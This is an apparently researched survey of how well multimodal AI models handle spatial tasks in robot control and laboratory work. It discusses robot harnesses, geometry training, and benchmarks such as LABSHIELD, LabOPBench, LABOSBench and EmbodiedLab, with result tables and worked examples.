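Ten attempts is a small sample, but if the controls made no difference, all five failures would occur with the original controls only about 1.6% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real. The savings per success are larger than the savings per attempt because half of the attempts with the original controls failed. The original controls cost about $329 per success, about 26 times as much as the modified ones.

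The new tools, developed with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, let Astra adjust the speed of its movements and send several commands without waiting for a response in between. Astra can therefore do more with each call, which would matter if some of the failed attempts were running out of calls. Because the tools don't tell the model where a bottle is, it must already have had enough spatial skill to stand the bottles up. Someone who saw only the first result might have blamed Astra's spatial reasoning for failures that happened because the harness made it work too slowly.

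Better tools can also supply information, as the cursor did. Le Fil Robotique's *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) describes a harness that lets a model request calibrated depth, measurements between points and possible grips on an object. With it, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 77.8% on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with rearranged objects and altered instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.1% with ordinary colour pictures. The model and the harness both changed, so the 17-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the harness alone. If Astra is the better model for controlling robots, as its other results suggest, the harness contributed more than 17 points. Some of that may come from the suggested grips, which leave the model with less physical reasoning to do.

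Simpler controls can also make performance worse. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested Astra on a real two-armed robot. When Astra chose the movements from camera images, it succeeded 90% of the time on a test of selecting objects, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When it had to pick from a list of ready-made motions using text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier version of the test. This interface removed both the images and the freedom to choose a movement, so either change could be responsible. The result fits the earlier finding that newer models perform worse when words replace images.

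### Building blocks that people design

A model can write a program using functions that engineers have prepared, a middle option between choosing every movement and picking from a fixed list. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the work those functions do. It tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, including stacking cubes, inserting a peg and handing an object from one arm to another. Each model attempted each task 100 times in each of the following settings.

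| Building blocks | Source of object positions |
|---|---|
| Large steps designed by people | The simulator's exact values |
| Large steps designed by people | Software that processes colour and depth images |
| Basic functions, with examples of their use | The same software |
| Basic functions, without examples | The same software |

A high-level function might return a ready-to-use grip for a named object. With basic functions, the model has to find the object's outline in the image, calculate a position from the depth readings, choose a grip and call software that works out the joint angles.

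Average success fell at each step down the table. The first step changes only the source of the positions, so it isolates the effect of perception. The second removes work that engineers had done in advance, although the added examples replace a little of it. Crashed programs explain only part of the decline in the lower two settings, so the models also wrote programs that ran but did the wrong thing.

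Fu and colleagues conclude that large, ready-made building blocks can hide poor low-level reasoning. If a block already specifies how to approach a cube from above, the model doesn't have to work that out. The blocks also limit what a program can do. Models given basic functions sometimes wrote a series of fallback methods for finding an object, which the larger blocks didn't allow.

No model matched programs written by people, which succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. But the comparison favours the people. The seven programmers, who co-wrote the paper and had at least two years' experience in robotics, could test and debug their programs, whereas the models had only one attempt.

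Most models improved when they could also see the results of their code and try again. They did worse with text output and a new camera picture after each attempt than with text output alone. They did best when a separate model described what had changed in the pictures and whether the task was complete. Opus 4.6 and 4.7, by contrast, did slightly better with pictures than with descriptions. This may be because they were choosing one movement at a time, whereas the models in CaP-X were writing programs. Fu and colleagues suspect that developers rarely train models to combine code with pictures of physical results. The describing model in CaP-X also compared pictures from before and after each attempt, which *Same Space or Not* found that models often get wrong.

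These results led to CaP-Agent0, which added the descriptions, a library of useful functions taken from earlier successful programs, and several models proposing solutions in parallel. Using only basic functions, it matched or exceeded the human programs on four of the seven tasks. When a simulated mobile robot had to pick up a radio, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 14 of 25 runs and the human program in 9, a difference that could be due to chance. The robot often lost sight of the radio when it got too close, and CaP-Agent0 succeeded by moving the robot to get a better view.

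CaP-Agent0 copes better than trained policies when the instruction changes, though its scores are also low. On LIBERO-PRO, the trained policy π0.5 averaged 25% success when objects had swapped places, but less than 1% when the instruction called for a different object. CaP-Agent0 averaged 20% and 16%. The trained policies' failures on these altered tasks help explain why MolmoAct did so well on the usual LIBERO tasks but failed completely on three new ones from the same scenes.

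According to *Robotics Harness Optimization*, CaP-Agent0's success rate falls from about 68% to 24% without repeated correction over multiple turns, and an attempt can require up to 66 model calls. That paper's method instead does the computing in advance, improving a library of code and then freezing it. The frozen library reached 70% with the same basic actions and no further corrections from a model. A laboratory could inspect the code before the robot moves, which is harder to do with decisions that a model makes during the run.

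Models can also build their own controls from real trials. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes ENPIRE, in which coding agents test a strategy on a robot, check the result and revise the training code. One agent wrote a check for pin insertion that combined visual alignment, gripper height and estimated force. The agents reached success rates of up to 99% on some difficult tasks. But when three agents tried to make a robot push a T-shaped block into position, all three succeeded in simulation and two failed on the real robot. The researchers attribute the failures to the robot's dynamics, friction and the movement of the object. A better interface can give a model many more chances to solve the problems of physical contact, but it doesn't remove them.

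### Training on geometry

Developers can train a model to estimate a measurement instead of supplying it during the task. In *Embodied3DBench*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated 1.3 million questions and answers from simulated robot tasks and used them to further train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. A separate set of 21,000 questions covers information a robot would need, such as where to grip a toy bus, or where and in which direction to pull a drawer. The table shows scores out of 100 on questions about three-dimensional space.

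| Type of question | Before training | After training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects and parts | 21.0 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Matching a point between two views | 42.1 | 68.4 | 66.1 |
| Distances and directions | 65.2 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Where and in which direction to act | 28.5 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| The gripper's path | 44.5 | 65.5 | 68.6 |
| Where to grip | 39.4 | 89.3 | 70.2 |
| Average | 40.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 |

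GPT-5, the best of the 13 models before this training, averaged 47.8. A small model can evidently learn a lot of geometry from enough examples. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5 additional views of the scene to reason about, but its scores on six kinds of three-dimensional question rose by only 0.2 to 2.7 points.

The trained model scored higher than people on every kind of question except the gripper's path, but this does not show that it is better than people at handling objects. People can open a drawer without being able to state the position of its handle in metres, which mostly explains their score of 42.7 for where and how to act. The correct answer to a question about grip is the place where the simulated gripper closed, so an equally good grip elsewhere can lose points. The same process generated the training and test questions, so some of the model's gain may come from learning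 the conventions of that process.

Whether the gain would help a robot is unknown. In a small test on LIBERO, Zhang and colleagues built two policies by putting different vision-language models inside π0.5. The policy with Qwen3-VL-4B learned faster and succeeded more often than the one with InternVL3.5-8B, which had scored lower on their questions. But the models differ in many other ways, and the test did not use the version of Qwen3-VL-4B with the additional training. A correlation across two models is very weak evidence that training one of them on geometry questions would improve its actions.

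DepthVLA is a better test of whether depth information helps robot policies. Yuan and colleagues started with π0, which combines a vision-language model with a part that generates movements, and added a module that estimates depth from ordinary colour pictures. They had first trained this module on large collections of three-dimensional scenes. The movement generator can use the module's intermediate calculations, which hold more detail than a finished depth map. The researchers compared DepthVLA with their own copy of π0, identical except for the missing module, and trained both policies on the same robot data.

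| Test | Copy of π0 | DepthVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, four tasks | 58.8% | 74.8% |
| LIBERO | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Real two-armed robot, progress score | 65% | 79% |
| Real robot with fewer demonstrations, progress score | 45% | 63% |

On the simulated arm, success at stacking blocks rose from 30.0% to 62.5%, and at picking up an eggplant from 59.2% to 89.2%. Success at placing a spoon fell from 81.7% to 75.8%, but with 120 runs per policy, that difference could be due to chance. The copy could already do most LIBERO tasks, and the gain there could also be due to chance. On the real robot, the module helped with stacking blocks and avoiding collisions around a microwave, but not with tidying a desk. The progress score includes partial credit, so it overstates how often the robot finished the task.

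When Yuan and colleagues gave the module no prior training in depth, the simulated arm succeeded only 51.0% of the time, less often than with the policy that had no module, so the gain doesn't come simply from making the policy larger. Better depth estimates therefore do improve action, at least in a trained policy and on tasks that depend on depth.

Giving the policy exact depth worked less well than teaching it to estimate depth. On LIBERO, a version given the simulator's true depth succeeded 93.3% of the time, slightly less often than the copy of π0 with no depth information. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the policy can rely on one source of information at the expense of others. As with the depth maps in Anthropic's tests, correct measurements were not enough when the system had not learned to use them properly.

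Training can also improve a model's use of tools without improving its vision. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small text-only coding model, on three simulated tasks by rewarding programs that worked. Separate perception software located the objects. On a real arm, the model's success rate rose from 24% to 84% for lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% for stacking one, with 25 attempts at each. Programs written by human experts succeeded 92% and 84% of the time.

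### The model's share and the connection's share

Under the formula at the start, the effects of a model and its connection to a robot multiply, so neither contributes a fixed share of the result. A tool also helps more when the model can use it well. Still, experimenters can change one while holding the other roughly constant. Robocurve's large improvement on the block and bowl came from a new model, and its improvement on the bottles came from new controls. Either change can turn a system that mostly or often fails into one that nearly always works.

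These tools also differ in how much spatial work they do for the model. Robocurve's new controls mostly saved Astra time and calls, so the success with the bottles reflects the model's own ability to locate and move them. The cursor measured distances that the models had trouble estimating, and MolmoAct and the large building blocks in CaP-X did most of the spatial work. Good results with the last three are evidence that the whole system works, but not that the model inside it understands space.

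For jobs about as demanding as standing a bottle upright, most of the limit that remained in November 2026 probably came from how models were connected to robots. Models had much more trouble keeping track of their own position over a long route. None of the aids Berman and colleagues tried got a model around the office, although newer models might do better. Mythos Preview also failed 68% of the time with the cursor, and some of those failures may have come from problems with grip and movement that measuring distance would not solve.

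A laboratory could avoid many of these problems by using fixed equipment with known positions, so that the model rarely has to estimate a distance. Where it does rely on depth estimates, much laboratory glass and plastic could be a problem. Yuan and colleagues report that their module can perform poorly on thin edges, blank surfaces and reflective or transparent objects.

The puzzle piece is still harder than Robocurve's bottles, which don't require half-millimetre accuracy. One way to find the cause of Astra's failures would be to give it the slot's measured position and angle and repeat the 20 attempts. If the success rate rose sharply, the model had been misjudging the location. If it stayed near 10%, the cause would more likely be how Astra steers or what happens once the piece touches the edge.

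## Tests on laboratory images and instrument screens

Laboratories are harder for a model to interpret visually than kitchens or offices because they contain glass, small scales printed on glassware, crowded instrument displays, and hazards that depend on where objects are. Researchers have tested multimodal models on these difficulties with photographs, measurement data and simulated control panels.

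### What a laboratory adds to an ordinary scene

Triangulation can fail on clear glass, because a pixel on a beaker mostly shows whatever is behind it. For the pair of cameras in the first example, f × B is 36 pixel-metres, so the front of a beaker half a metre away should have a disparity of 72 pixels. If the software matches a label 10 cm behind the glass, it finds 60 pixels and calculates a depth of 60 cm. A gripper sent to that depth will hit the beaker. Projected infrared dots help little, since most of them pass through the glass. A model working from ordinary pictures has to find the beaker from faint edges, highlights and distortions of the background.

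Liquid in a narrow cylinder has a curved surface, the meniscus, and chemists usually read the volume at its lowest point, at eye level. That point is in the middle of the cylinder, but the scale is on the front. If a camera looks down at an angle θ, the meniscus lines up in the image with a mark that is too high by r tan θ, where r is the inner radius. For a 100 ml cylinder with a radius of 1.4 cm and a camera tilted by 10 degrees, the error is 0.25 cm, or about 1.5 ml. A model can read the mark correctly and still get the volume wrong if it doesn't allow for the camera's position.

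Instrument software often puts menus, sliders, graphs and a live image on one screen. At Claude's lower resolution limit, a digit 12 pixels high on a 1920-by-1080 display shrinks to 9 pixels. If the model misses a decimal point, it misreads the value by a factor of at least ten.

Hazards often depend on how objects are arranged. A closed bottle of ethanol on a shelf is fairly safe, but an open one beside a lit burner can start a fire. Lists of the objects in pictures of these two scenes might be almost the same.

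### Naming things and working out their structure

MaCBench, an early test of these abilities, has 1,153 questions on chemistry and materials science, covering data extraction from publications, carrying out experiments and interpreting results. Of these questions, 779 are multiple choice and 374 need a numerical answer, which usually has to be within 1% of the correct value. The benchmark first appeared in November 2024, in the preprint *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024). In the version that *Nature Computational Science* published in August 2025, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2025) tested four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

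| Material | Easier question | Average accuracy | Harder question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory photographs | Identify the equipment | 77% | Compare the hazards of two set-ups | 46% |
| Molecules | Match a hand drawing to a written formula | 80% | Say how two isomers are related | 24% |
| Crystal structures | Count the kinds of atom | 85% | Name the symmetry group | 45% |
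| X-ray diffraction patterns | Find the highest peak | 74% | Rank the peaks by height | 28% |

Alampara and colleagues describe the recognition of equipment as near-perfect, but that can only apply to the best models, given the average of 77%.

The question about isomers is the most clearly spatial. Isomers contain the same atoms in different arrangements, and some pairs differ only in being mirror images, like left and right hands. A flat drawing uses wedges and dashed lines to show which bonds point towards the viewer and which point away. The models scored 24% when labelling such arrangements, compared with 22% for random guessing. Models have similar trouble with mental rotation in general image tests. The result is weaker evidence of how they would perform at a laboratory bench, because a model that misreads a drawn molecule might still place a pipette correctly.

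Models did better on every task when they received the same information as text instead of a picture. The gain was nearly 35% for the positions of peaks in a diffraction pattern, but only four percentage points for the volumes of crystal cells. This favours reading a temperature through an instrument driver, which returns a number, over pointing a camera at the display. Plainer wording helped on some tasks, and step-by-step instructions helped most models, though not Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

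Models also did better on crystals that appear more often in web searches, even when they only had to count the kinds of atom. Alampara and colleagues take this as a sign that models match remembered patterns. Another possible reason is that well-known crystals, such as table salt, tend to have simpler structures.

Newer models still get more than a quarter of the questions wrong. In spring 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 72.6% and the smaller GPT-5-nano scored 68.8% on Inspect's *MaCBench*, a rerun with the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. These totals combine easy and hard topics, so scores on the spatial questions may have improved more or less than the rest. Models newer than those from 2024 also still have difficulty with pictures. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025) tested 40 models, including GPT-5, and found that removing the picture sometimes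 raised accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning consistently helped in those exams but brought no consistent gain on SpatiaLab's questions about everyday scenes.

### Spotting a hazard and responding to it

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge when a laboratory robot should stop. They photographed 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, using cameras on an Astribot robot's head, torso and two wrists. Some tasks were single actions, such as pouring, and others took the robot across the laboratory. Each task has one of four risk levels.

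| Level | Scene | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Harmless materials and no glassware | Carry out the task |
| S1 | A standard procedure, perhaps with glassware or mild irritants | Check, correct any problem and continue |
| S2 | Broken glass, an unsealed chemical or a possible leak | Stop and alert a person |
| S3 | A danger of severe reactions, poisoning or explosion | Refuse |

The models first answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions. In a second test, they had to list what was unsafe, explain the danger, choose a risk level and write a plan. The safety score averages ten measures of those answers. The last column covers S2 and S3 scenes.

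| | Multiple choice | Safety score | Serious risks rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained in the field | 92.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 78.5% | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.7% | 51.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 32.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7% | 28.6% |

The o3 model had the highest multiple-choice score but underestimated nearly half of the serious risks. Sun and colleagues conclude that models with explicit reasoning underestimate risks less often, although o3, which is such a model, did worse than GPT-4o.

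The two scores are not directly comparable, because several of the ten measures compare lists and lower the score for every item that appears on only one of them. Suppose the annotators list an open bottle and broken glass, and a model lists the open bottle, a wet floor and a missing label. Only one of the four items appears on both lists, so the overlap is 25%. GPT-5.2 found 70.4% of the annotated unsafe factors on average, but only 41.8% of the factors it named were on the annotators' lists. Its low overlap therefore came more from naming factors the annotators had not listed than from missing ones they had. GPT-4o found only 33.1% of the annotated factors.

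The underestimated risks are clearer evidence of a gap between knowing a safety rule and applying it to a scene. The models' instructions included safety rules, and the models did substantially worse without them. GPT-5.2 answered 88.6% of the questions about cause and effect correctly, so it could evidently reason about many dangers when a question pointed to them. But it rated about a third of the serious scenes too low.

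The models' responses also depended on the kind of danger. GPT-4o refused 88.1% of the S3 tasks, but stopped and raised an alert in only 42.9% of the S2 scenes. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the figures were 83.3% and 53.6%. One possible reason is that the danger of handling an explosive is clear from the instruction alone, while detecting the danger of a cracked beaker requires noticing the crack.

Sun and colleagues identify transparent apparatus as a major weakness. In their maps of the models' attention, the internal weight given to each part of a picture, most of the weight falls on opaque objects with strong contrast and little falls on the glassware. Attention is an imperfect guide to the information a model uses, but other results in the study fit this explanation. Raising the resolution from 300 by 300 pixels to 700 by 700 improved recognition of glassware and hazard symbols. The wrist cameras,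 which were closest to the objects, were more useful for small hazards than the distant cameras, although all four together worked best.

In *From Sensing to Reasoning*, GPT models detected transparent vessels accurately, but no model exceeded 80% overall when it also had to follow a laboratory protocol and safety constraints. Detecting a beaker is also easier than locating its rim precisely enough to grip the beaker or pour into it.

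### From an observation to a decision

Experiments also go wrong in ways that are not dangerous, and someone has to decide what to do next. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 756 such decisions. Twenty-two people with laboratory experience wrote the questions from real photographs, instrument screens and measurements, and two other experts reviewed each question. The models gave free-text answers, which earned three points if complete, two if correct but incomplete, one if partly useful, and none if wrong or unsafe. The percentages are shares of the available points.

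| Stage or field | Questions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 67 | 49.1% | 49.0% | 40.2% |
| Monitoring | 30 | 65.0% | 52.5% | 50.8% |
| Separating and purifying products | 425 | 40.3% | 39.0% | 34.9% |
| Identifying products | 142 | 47.4% | 47.1% | 41.7% |
| Materials science | 92 | 59.8% | 52.9% | 52.2% |
| All questions | 756 | 45.8% | 43.6% | 39.4% |

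The lowest overall score was 28.8%, for Intern-S1-Pro. The totals depend heavily on one technique, thin-layer chromatography, which accounts for 201 questions. In this technique, a chemist puts a spot of a mixture near the bottom of a coated plate, and a solvent climbing the plate carries different compounds different distances. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0% on the chromatography questions.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded all the answers, including their own. Two experts regraded a sample of Claude's answers, and their average scores were within 1.4 points of the automated averages in every category. The experts did not regrade the two grading models' answers, but on a smaller set, GPT-5.5 scored its own answers slightly lower than Gemini did.

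On those 100 questions, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five PhD-level participants averaged 45.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%. Both models were within the PhD participants' range of 40.8% to 48.4%. With so few people, the 2.2-point gap between Claude and the PhD average is too small to establish that the PhD participants were better. The human scores also show that the questions are hard and the marking is strict.

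The models did use the pictures, since their average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3% when Li and colleagues replaced each picture with one from another question on the same technique. They still earned about half of their usual points, presumably from the text and general chemical knowledge, so a plausible answer does not prove that a model has read the plate or screen it was shown.

Two experts then looked for the causes of incomplete or wrong answers from the three best models. They assigned 257 labels to 159 answers and left another 107 unlabelled because no cause was clear.

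| Error | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| Misreading or missing evidence | 40.0% |
| A diagnosis or action that conflicts with the evidence | 35.8% |
| Misinterpreting a chemical signal, such as a peak | 7.8% |
| Applying a general rule that does not fit the case | 7.3% |
| Treating a normal state as a fault | 4.7% |
| Other errors of experimental method | 4.4% |

One model misdiagnosed a chromatography plate as overloaded with sample. The spots were normal, and the separation was poor because the solvent was unsuitable. Someone who followed the model's diagnosis would have prepared a new plate and got the same poor separation.

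In one example of a conflicting action, a chemist needed to know what the whole of a solid and liquid mixture contained. The right procedure was to stir the mixture, take a sample containing both parts and dissolve it. The model proposed filtering or spinning out the solid and analysing only the clear liquid. That is a common way to protect an instrument from blockages, but here it would have discarded part of what the chemist wanted to measure.

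### Operating an instrument through its software

Many instruments have no driver that a model can call, only a program designed for people. *LABOSBENCH* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) simulates eight instruments in a browser, including electron and optical microscopes, and divides their operation into 96 steps. At each turn, the model receives an instruction and a screenshot and responds with an action such as a click, a drag or typed text. The researchers tested each step twice, allowing up to 50 actions per attempt.

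| Category | Example | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with GTA1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and sample handling | Open the chamber | 82.4% | 82.4% | 94.1% |
| Activation and alignment | Centre a laser spot | 40.9% | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| Measurement settings | Choose a scan rate | 63.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Running the experiment | Start the scan | 35.7% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| Processing and saving | Save the image | 62.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

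GTA1, a harness that adds planning and checking, raised GPT-5.5's average score across the eight instruments to 81.4%, while people scored 92.4%. Another harness, VLAA-GUI, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average from 62.0% to 45.6%.

The alignment category also contains simple switches, so its average understates the difficulty of the steps that require adjustment. GPT-5.5 failed both attempts at 11 of the category's 22 steps. Nine of those involved adjusting something, such as a laser, a lens or a probe, until it looked right or reached the right place. The other two were choosing a voltage from a menu and turning on a lamp.

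Models can usually find and drag a slider but have trouble deciding where to leave it, as two steps on the optical microscope show. Closing the field diaphragm, an opening that limits the light, requires pushing a slider all the way to the right, and ten of the 12 systems did this in both attempts. Focusing the diaphragm's edge requires stopping a slider when the edge looks sharp, and all 12 systems failed both attempts.

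Alignment has no labelled target and one adjustment may disturb another, whereas a button has a label, needs one click and usually changes something obvious. To centre a target, the model must also work out how each control moves the image. In many optical microscopes, for example, the image is inverted, so moving the sample to the right shifts the image to the left. A model that assumes the image moves in the same direction as the sample will move the target further from the centre with every correction.

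Only GPT-5.5 with GTA1 aligned the laser in the scanning probe microscope, in one of two attempts. In the tests of the Model Hardware Standard, Claude aligned a real laser with a script. Writing code may avoid much of the trouble with sliders, though those tests also used a different model and apparatus.

Zou and colleagues also ran whole workflows with GPT-5.5, ten times per instrument. It succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs on three instruments and in none on the other five, an average of 26.3%. They attribute the low average to accumulated errors, but a simpler explanation for most of it may be that GPT-5.5 can't do some of the steps at all. Each of the five instruments had at least two steps that it had failed in both separate attempts, and being unable to do even one step would make every run fail.

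However, two failed attempts do not show that a model cannot do a step. GPT-5.5 twice failed to choose a specimen from a menu on the X-ray instrument, but completed that instrument's whole workflow in six of ten runs. People also missed the equivalent of two of the 14 steps on the scanning probe microscope, so a few steps may have unclear instructions or overly strict checks.

### Focusing an electron microscope

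A scanning electron microscope moves a narrow beam of electrons across a sample and builds a picture point by point. The picture is sharpest when the beam is narrowest at the sample's surface, and the focus control moves that narrowest point up or down. In LabOSBench, the model looks at the screen, changes the focus, receives a new screenshot and decides whether to continue.

Suppose the control runs from 0 to 100 and the picture is sharpest at 62, a value the model is not given. The picture gets blurrier as the control moves away from 62.

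| Setting tried | Distance from 62 | What the model can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22 | The picture is blurred, but the direction is unknown |
| 50 | 12 | Sharper, so continue upwards |
| 60 | 2 | Sharper again, so continue |
| 70 | 8 | Blurrier, so the best setting is between 50 and 70 |
| 65 | 3 | Slightly blurrier than at 60, so it is between 50 and 65 |
| 62 | 0 | The sharpest picture so far |

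The model can't tell from the first picture which way to change the setting, because 40 and 84 are equally far from the best setting, 62, and would be equally blurred. It has to make a trial movement and compare two pictures. The comparisons get harder as it approaches 62. The difference between 40 and 50 is obvious, but 60 and 65 are 2 and 3 away from the best setting, and the sharper picture is no longer on the screen when the model compares them. To confirm that 62 is best, the model has to try a setting on each side. If it stops at 60, the image may be slightly blurred, and if it misjudges one comparison, it may search the wrong half of the range.

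Zou and colleagues measured the quality of the result by comparing the picture with a sharp reference. Their measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/E)

for a picture with 256 shades of grey, where E is the root-mean-square difference between matching pixels. If E is 25.5 shades, the PSNR is 20 decibels, and halving E adds about 6. PSNR is an imperfect measure of focus because a change in brightness or a small sideways shift also lowers it.

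GPT-5.5 had the highest PSNR and the highest success rate at this task. Eight of the 12 systems succeeded on both attempts, so models can sometimes carry out such a loop. But 11 of the 12 failed both attempts to focus a transmission electron microscope, which sends its beam through the sample. The two simulations may differ in how much the picture changes with each adjustment or in how sharp it has to be. They also leave out the delays and calibration errors of a real microscope. With a delay, a model could judge a setting by a picture taken before the change took effect.

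### How many of the errors are spatial

Spatial errors differ from misreadings, where the model observes something incorrectly, and from gaps in scientific judgement, where it observes correctly but then draws a bad conclusion or takes a bad action. LABSHIELD's multiple-choice questions roughly follow this division, and GPT-5.2's scores on them show that its main difficulty was not spatial.

| What the question tests | Main ability | GPT-5.2 |
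|---|---|---|
| The state of an object | Reading the scene | 61.8% |
| Hazard symbols | Reading the scene | 71.4% |
| Identifying objects | Reading the scene | 74.7% |
| Spatial relations | Spatial reasoning | 69.4% |
| The order of steps | Judgement | 72.1% |
| The next step | Judgement | 77.7% |
| Cause and effect | Judgement | 88.6% |

LabOPBench's experts used no label for spatial errors. Some of the errors they labelled as misreadings may be spatial, since the result on a chromatography plate depends on how far the spots have moved. The proposal to filter out the solid was an error of judgement, because the model would have made the same mistake with a perfect view of the flask.

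On LabOSBench, a model makes a spatial error if it moves a sample the wrong way while centring it. Focusing mostly tests whether the model can compare two levels of blur and search efficiently. If it leaves the picture blurred because it thinks the picture is sharp, it has misread the image. Setting the white balance on the optical microscope also takes some judgement, because the model must first move to an empty part of the slide. If it sets the balance on stained tissue, the colours will be wrong even if every click lands in the right place.

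## Simulated laboratory experiments

Tests that use photographs and instrument screens measure a model's understanding of a laboratory but don't require it to handle anything. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) requires handling too, in a simulated laboratory with 35 experiments in mechanics, electricity, optics, thermal physics and chemistry. The model works at each bench using a robot arm with a two-finger gripper, and sees the bench through two fixed cameras and one on the arm's wrist. A task card gives it a goal, such as finding the stiffness of a spring, and some rules, but no procedure.

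Thirty of the experiments have a definite answer, usually a measured quantity. In the other five, the model has to get the best result the apparatus allows, such as the strongest bridge. The simulator draws new values for the hidden quantities each time it sets up an experiment, so a model can't recall an answer. Guessing rarely works either, since even the best fixed answer to each of the 30 experiments would be close enough in only 4% of cases on average.

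In the main test, which Gao and colleagues call native control, the model receives camera images, the cameras' positions and the arm's state. It sends target angles for the arm's seven joints and commands to open or close the gripper. A solver converts a hand position into joint angles but doesn't check whether the arm will hit something on the way. The model can write code for everything else.

### From a weight to a scored answer

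In the spring experiment, the model loads a tray with weights and reads the spring's stretch from a pointer and a ruler. By Hooke's law, a mass m stretches a spring of stiffness k by x = mg/k, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the pointer moves s metres for each added kilogram, k = g/s. A successful run could go as follows.

1. The model finds a weight in the pictures, works out where the gripper should go and lifts the weight.
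2. It puts the weight in the tray, lets go and waits for the tray to stop moving.
3. It reads the pointer through a camera.
4. It repeats this until it has readings for at least four loads.
5. It returns the weights to their places.
6. It fits a straight line to the readings and submits its value for k, along with the readings it used. It can submit only once.

Suppose the true stiffness is 25 N/m and the model reads 14.0, 15.9, 17.9 and 19.8 cm with loads of 50, 100, 150 and 200 g. The best-fit line has a slope of 0.388 metres per kilogram, so the estimated stiffness is 9.81/0.388 = 25.3 N/m.

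The scoring rule divides the error by the permitted error:

e = |submitted value − true value| / tolerance

The tolerance for the spring is 2%, or 0.5 N/m here, so e is about 0.6. An answer is accurate enough if e is at most 1. If an experiment asks for several quantities, the largest e is used. If the model had misread 19.8 as 18.8, the same fit would have given 29.9 N/m and an e of about 10.

To pass, a model must give an accurate answer that agrees with a fit to the readings it cites. Each reading must match what the instrument showed while the tray was still and untouched. The model must also leave the bench in order, so it fails if it finds the right stiffness but leaves a weight lying on its side.

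Gao and colleagues use six milestones to record how far each run gets. The last column gives approximate equivalents for the spring.

| Milestone | Requirement | Spring experiment |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | The robot acts on the apparatus | It lifts a weight |
| L2 | The apparatus is ready for a measurement | A weight rests in the tray, and the gripper has let go |
| L3 | The model has one valid reading | A picture shows the pointer while the tray is still |
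| L4 | It has enough valid readings | It has readings for four loads |
| L5 | The answer is accurate and the evidence is valid | The stiffness is within 2% |
| L6 | The bench is in order | The weights are back in their places |

A run must pass the milestones in order, and only L6 counts as success. A separate process score gives 10 points for each of the first four milestones and 30 for each of the last two. The run with the fallen weight would therefore earn 70 of 100 points but count as a failure.

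### Success rates under native control

The 18 basic experiments in the table can be done with a standard procedure fixed in advance. The 12 advanced ones require further decisions, such as choosing each condition based on earlier readings.

| Model | All 35 | Basic | Advanced | Best result (5) | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4% | 38.9% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 64.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.7% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 62.5 |
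| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.7% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 10.0% | 53.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 35.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 8.6% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.9% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% | 17.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.3 |

These percentages are consistent with two runs per experiment, or 70 runs per model. Opus 5.5 would then have succeeded 29 times and GPT-6 Astra 25 times, a gap too small to show which is better. The gap between the top three models and the other four is much too large to be chance. Gao and colleagues ran the Claude and GPT models at medium reasoning effort. They did not test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the two best models in AA-Robotics-Sim.

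A reference program that used the public interface and had no access to the hidden values met the tolerance on all 30 experiments with a definite answer, so the experiments can be done.

Stronger and weaker models failed at different stages. The four weaker models failed in 60% to 90% of their runs before they had enough readings. About half of the top three models' failures came after that point. Of their runs with enough readings, 73% to 82% reached L5, but only 55% to 79% of those passed the last check, which in most experiments is the state of the bench. So the success rate understates how often these models found the right answer. A scientist nearby could pick up a fallen weight, but an unattended robot might knock into it during the next experiment.

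Gao and colleagues also rescored the 30 experiments with tolerances ten times as wide. The average success rate rose only from 19.3% to 20.7%, and they conclude that models seldom lack precision. But they kept the other checks, including the one that compares each cited reading with the instrument, and the misread 18.8 would fail that check at any tolerance. The result shows that slightly inaccurate answers are rare, but it gives little indication of how many runs fail because of a misread digit.

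### True depth, ready-made routines and executed operations

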